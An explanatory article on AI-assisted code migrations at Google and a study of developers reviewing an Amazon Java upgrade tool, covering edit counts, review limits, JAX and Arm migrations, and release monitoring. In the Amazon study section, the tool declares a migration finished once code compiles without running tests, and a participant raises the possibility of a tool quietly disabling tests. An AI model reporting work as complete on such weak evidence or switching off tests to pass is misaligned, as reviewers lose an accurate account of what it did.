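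Developers wrote some of the 152 human-only changes while they were learning to use the system on small IDs, so not all of these changes represent failures by the model. The model did perform poorly on Dart, a language it had seen little of in training, so IDs that appeared in a lot of Dart code needed more manual work.

Ziftci and colleagues also report 93,574 "edits", of which the model made 69.46%. An edit is a single character added, deleted or replaced, and the average code change contains only about 157 of them. The number of edits is a poor guide to effort. In the toy-shop example, changing the 31 to 63 counts as two edits, while changing a test ID from `1` to `10000000001L` counts as eleven, even though the first change fixes a real fault and is much easier to miss.

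The method also counts work that people undo. If the model adds eleven characters and a developer removes them, the method credits each of them with eleven edits, even though the line ends up unchanged. The model's 69.46% is therefore its share of the edits, including some that never entered the codebase.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* reports that in most cases people had to revert at least some of the model's edits, which were wrong or unnecessary. Google therefore invested more in having the model check its own work. The same paper puts the model's share of the submitted code modifications at 80%, probably because it covers a different set of changes.

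### What a reviewer can judge

The developer running a migration and the code owner bring different knowledge to a review. Two of Google's developers submitted 541 of the 595 changes, so they had plenty of chances to learn the model's usual mistakes. The code owners knew their programs better but saw much less of the migration. If each change had one reviewer, the average reviewer saw about two changes.

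A study of Amazon's tool shows how hard it can be to review a migration without either kind of knowledge. In *Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration*, M, Omidvar-Tehrani and Anubhai (2024) watched 11 developers review upgrades from Java 8 to Java 17. The researchers worked at AWS, which sells the tool. Each developer had 20 to 40 minutes to decide whether the tool's upgrade of an open-source project was good enough to use. Some developers received a version that built successfully, and others one that didn't.

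The developers wanted to direct the tool before it started and review its work afterwards. One wanted the smallest change that would build on Java 17, while another wanted the upgraded code to use features added to Java since version 8. These are different definitions of a finished upgrade, and a reviewer can't fairly judge the result without knowing which one the tool was meant to meet.

Six of the 11 developers gave up on the review and restarted the upgrade from scratch. One of them had tried to check the new version of a library and found two articles that disagreed. Later in the session, this developer concluded that the tool's suggestion had been correct but incomplete. Another developer trusted a wrong result for the whole session. This developer tried to debug the errors and questioned the tool's work only when the interviewer asked about it.

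The developers also wanted better evidence than a successful build. In one example, according to the project's notes, the tool changed the Java version, fixed two build errors and treated the migration as complete once the code compiled. The notes don't mention running any tests. One participant pointed out that if a tool doesn't show its test results, it could have turned off all the tests. Another wanted checks on the whole system and its deployment, because passing unit tests would not be enough.

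M and colleagues chose unfamiliar projects on purpose, so code owners would probably do better than the developers in the study. The sample was also small, and the tool has since changed. Still, the study gives a reason not to treat all approvals as equally good evidence, since an approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer trusted a wrong edit or carefully checked a correct one.

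### Review limits the speed

In Google's JUnit migration, the model could produce new tests faster than people could review them, so Google capped the number of changes it generated each week. Google migrated 5,359 files in three months, or roughly 400 a week, but this rate was limited by the reviewers' capacity rather than the model's speed.

In the Joda-Time migration, the team started with directories where it already had reviewers. The files left until last may therefore be those nobody has time to review. Bloomberg's many undecided pull requests suggest that such changes can wait a long time.

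A reviewer may also have to repair the code. If the model can't fix a test that covers several experiment flags, the reviewer has to decide what the test was meant to check and whether that behaviour still matters. This takes longer than approving a deleted line, and a weekly limit on files doesn't account for the difference.

An invented example shows why faster editing has a limited effect. Suppose a migration takes 100 hours by hand:

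- 20 hours to find the code
- 50 hours to edit it
- 30 hours to review and release it

If a migration takes 100 hours, 50 of them spent editing code, and a model makes the editing ten times as fast while nothing else changes, the job still takes 55 hours. That saves 45% of the time, which is below Google's 50% target. Google reports that AI sped up the code changes more than the whole job in all four migrations in its January 2025 paper.

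The developers on the ID migration used to start the tests themselves and wait for the results before they knew whether a change was ready to send. The new system runs the checks before review and sends developers only the edits that pass, so they spend less time on code that doesn't build.

### Correcting the migrated JAX models

Google measured the cost of review more directly in its move from TensorFlow to JAX. For two models that people had already migrated by hand, Nikolov and colleagues recorded how long an expert needed to review the agents' version and fix what was wrong with it:

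| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15 | 250 |
| Metrics | 50 | 300 |
| Migration by hand | About 16 hours | About 32 hours |
| Review and correction of the agents' version | About 2 hours | About 5 hours |

The expert's work ended when the model was ready to train and matched the quality of the manual migration. This is a more useful stopping point than a successful build because someone had to find and repair the missing parts to reach it. The comparison with manual migration may understate the benefit of using agents, since the agents always write unit tests and the experts who migrated the models by hand wrote none.

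But five hours is a short time to examine the larger model, which has about 4,000 lines of main code and another 20,000 in the files it depends on. An expert could easily miss a small numerical difference like the one in the Leaky ReLU example. Such errors might show up in production, but many of the migrated models had not yet reached it.

The hours also exclude later work. If a migrated model becomes unstable during training or makes predictions more slowly, an engineer has to find out why. Nikolov and colleagues want to build agents that can find and fix these problems.

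Review takes up a larger share of the work on small models. Experts estimated that the system made migrations of small open-source models only 1.7 times as fast. These models didn't take long to migrate by hand, and someone still had to read the generated code.

### Releasing the wider IDs

Airbnb's and Google's new test files don't run in the programs that customers use, so a release can't expose a test that has stopped checking something. Review may be the last chance to notice. Changes to production code can cause visible faults after release, which gives engineers another chance to catch them but also puts users at risk.

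Most of Google's small ID migrations needed no special release work. The two IDs that Google released slowly needed attention from the code owners first. One accounted for 185 of the 595 code changes. The model had made 71.8% of the edits for the other, but this didn't make the release any easier. Ziftci and colleagues write that their system did not help with this step.

A slow release can also miss a leftover cast to 32 bits. If the toy shop releases its 64-bit code while all its toy IDs are still small, the code may run for months before a new toy gets an ID too large for 32 bits.

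By then, the shop may not be able to return to the previous release, because the old code can't store the new toy's ID. So the shop should watch most closely when it starts issuing large IDs, and it could begin with a few test toys that customers can't buy.

### Moving Google's programs to Arm

Google's Arm migration gives the fullest published account of how changes reach production. Each software package goes through five steps, as Christopher and colleagues describe:

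1. **Test.** Engineers build the package for Arm, run its tests and fix whatever fails.
2. **Keep testing on both processors.** They change the package's settings so that Google's automatic tests also cover Arm, which helps catch later changes that would break it.
3. **Configure releases.** They set the package to produce versions for both x86 and Arm by default.
4. **Try the new version.** They run it on Arm machines, check its speed and stability, and fix any problems.
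5. **Allow full production use.** Borg, the system that assigns programs to Google's machines, can now run the package's production jobs on Arm.

A package can complete the first three steps without serving any users from an Arm machine, so a count of packages with Arm releases would overstate the number in full production.

Google began its Arm migration with about a dozen large applications, including its database systems Spanner and Bigtable. A small team met weekly with the engineers responsible for them and tracked bugs. Releases were manual, with careful tests of performance under load. The team went job by job, removing the restrictions that kept each program off Arm.

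Most of the work involved complicated build settings, problems with production configurations and tests that were too closely tied to the old machines. One engineer told Ranganathan and Dobson that most of the difficulty was "configs and boring stuff". Both the migration team and the application owners had expected to spend most of their time on differences between the processors. They did find some, such as calculations that gave slightly different results and code that relied on special x86 instructions.

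About 84% of the code changes adjusted build, test or release settings, and only about 1% adapted production code to Arm. A Gemini model sorted the changes into these categories, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is very large. At first, some packages looked worse than they were because almost nothing would build. A few fixes to shared libraries could get many of them working at once.

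### Automating the rest of the migration

Google had more than 100,000 packages to migrate, too many to repeat this process for each one. Even arranging a meeting with every team would have been impractical. For most packages, it used Rosie to send out small changes, often a single line in the release settings, and also automated the trial on Arm machines.

Code owners could refuse these changes. The refusal rate was 5% after about 300 packages and had fallen to 0.6% after about 600 more. Christopher and colleagues attribute the drop to careful choice of packages, growing trust in the automation, and messages that answered likely objections in advance.

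Google approved the changes in the final phase centrally and didn't ask each team, so the absence of refusals is weak evidence that every owner agreed. Central approval is easier to justify for a one-line setting than for rewritten code, particularly when an automatic monitor checks the program afterwards. However, the monitor then has to catch some problems that an owner might have foreseen.

Rosie can't respond when an Arm build or test fails for an unexpected reason, so Google also uses a repair agent, CogniPort. In its first evaluation, which used an older model, CogniPort had a 30% success rate. In a later update to their post, Ranganathan and Dobson report 73.5% using Gemini 3.1 Pro together with a specially trained version of Gemini 3 Flash. If the evaluation still contains the same 245 cases, successful repairs rose from about 74 to 180, leaving about 65 failures.

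In the first evaluation, CogniPort did worst on problems with memory, test settings and performance, although there were few examples of each. Google still plans to work with application owners on the harder changes, because the owners know their code well.

### When a program fails after release

Google monitors the Arm releases with CHAMP (Continuous Health Monitoring Platform), which compares copies of a program running on Arm with copies running on x86. If the Arm copies behave normally, CHAMP gradually runs more of them, first within one job and then across more jobs and groups of machines.

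If the Arm copies crash or return errors much more often, CHAMP withdraws the program from Arm and files a bug report for its owners. The x86 version remains available, so the service can keep running while they investigate. The retry 30 days later might succeed because the owners have fixed the program or another team has repaired a library it uses.

Christopher and colleagues report that Google rolled back the change for 1.8% of applications in one release-management system during early testing. The rate fell to 1% after engineers fixed some bugs, and was below 0.8% in the final phase. These low rates suggest that the automated process was stable, though they include only detected problems.

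Google also looks for hidden faults before release by routinely running its tests with sanitizers, tools that make certain memory errors cause a visible failure. Sanitizers can also expose data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordinating. A data race may cause no trouble on x86 but produce unpredictable results on Arm.

CHAMP is better suited to finding crashes, errors and slow programs than wrong results. If an invoicing program calculated the wrong amount on Arm but kept running at its usual speed, the monitor might not detect the problem, and the program could keep sending incorrect invoices until a test, an engineer or a customer caught the mistake.
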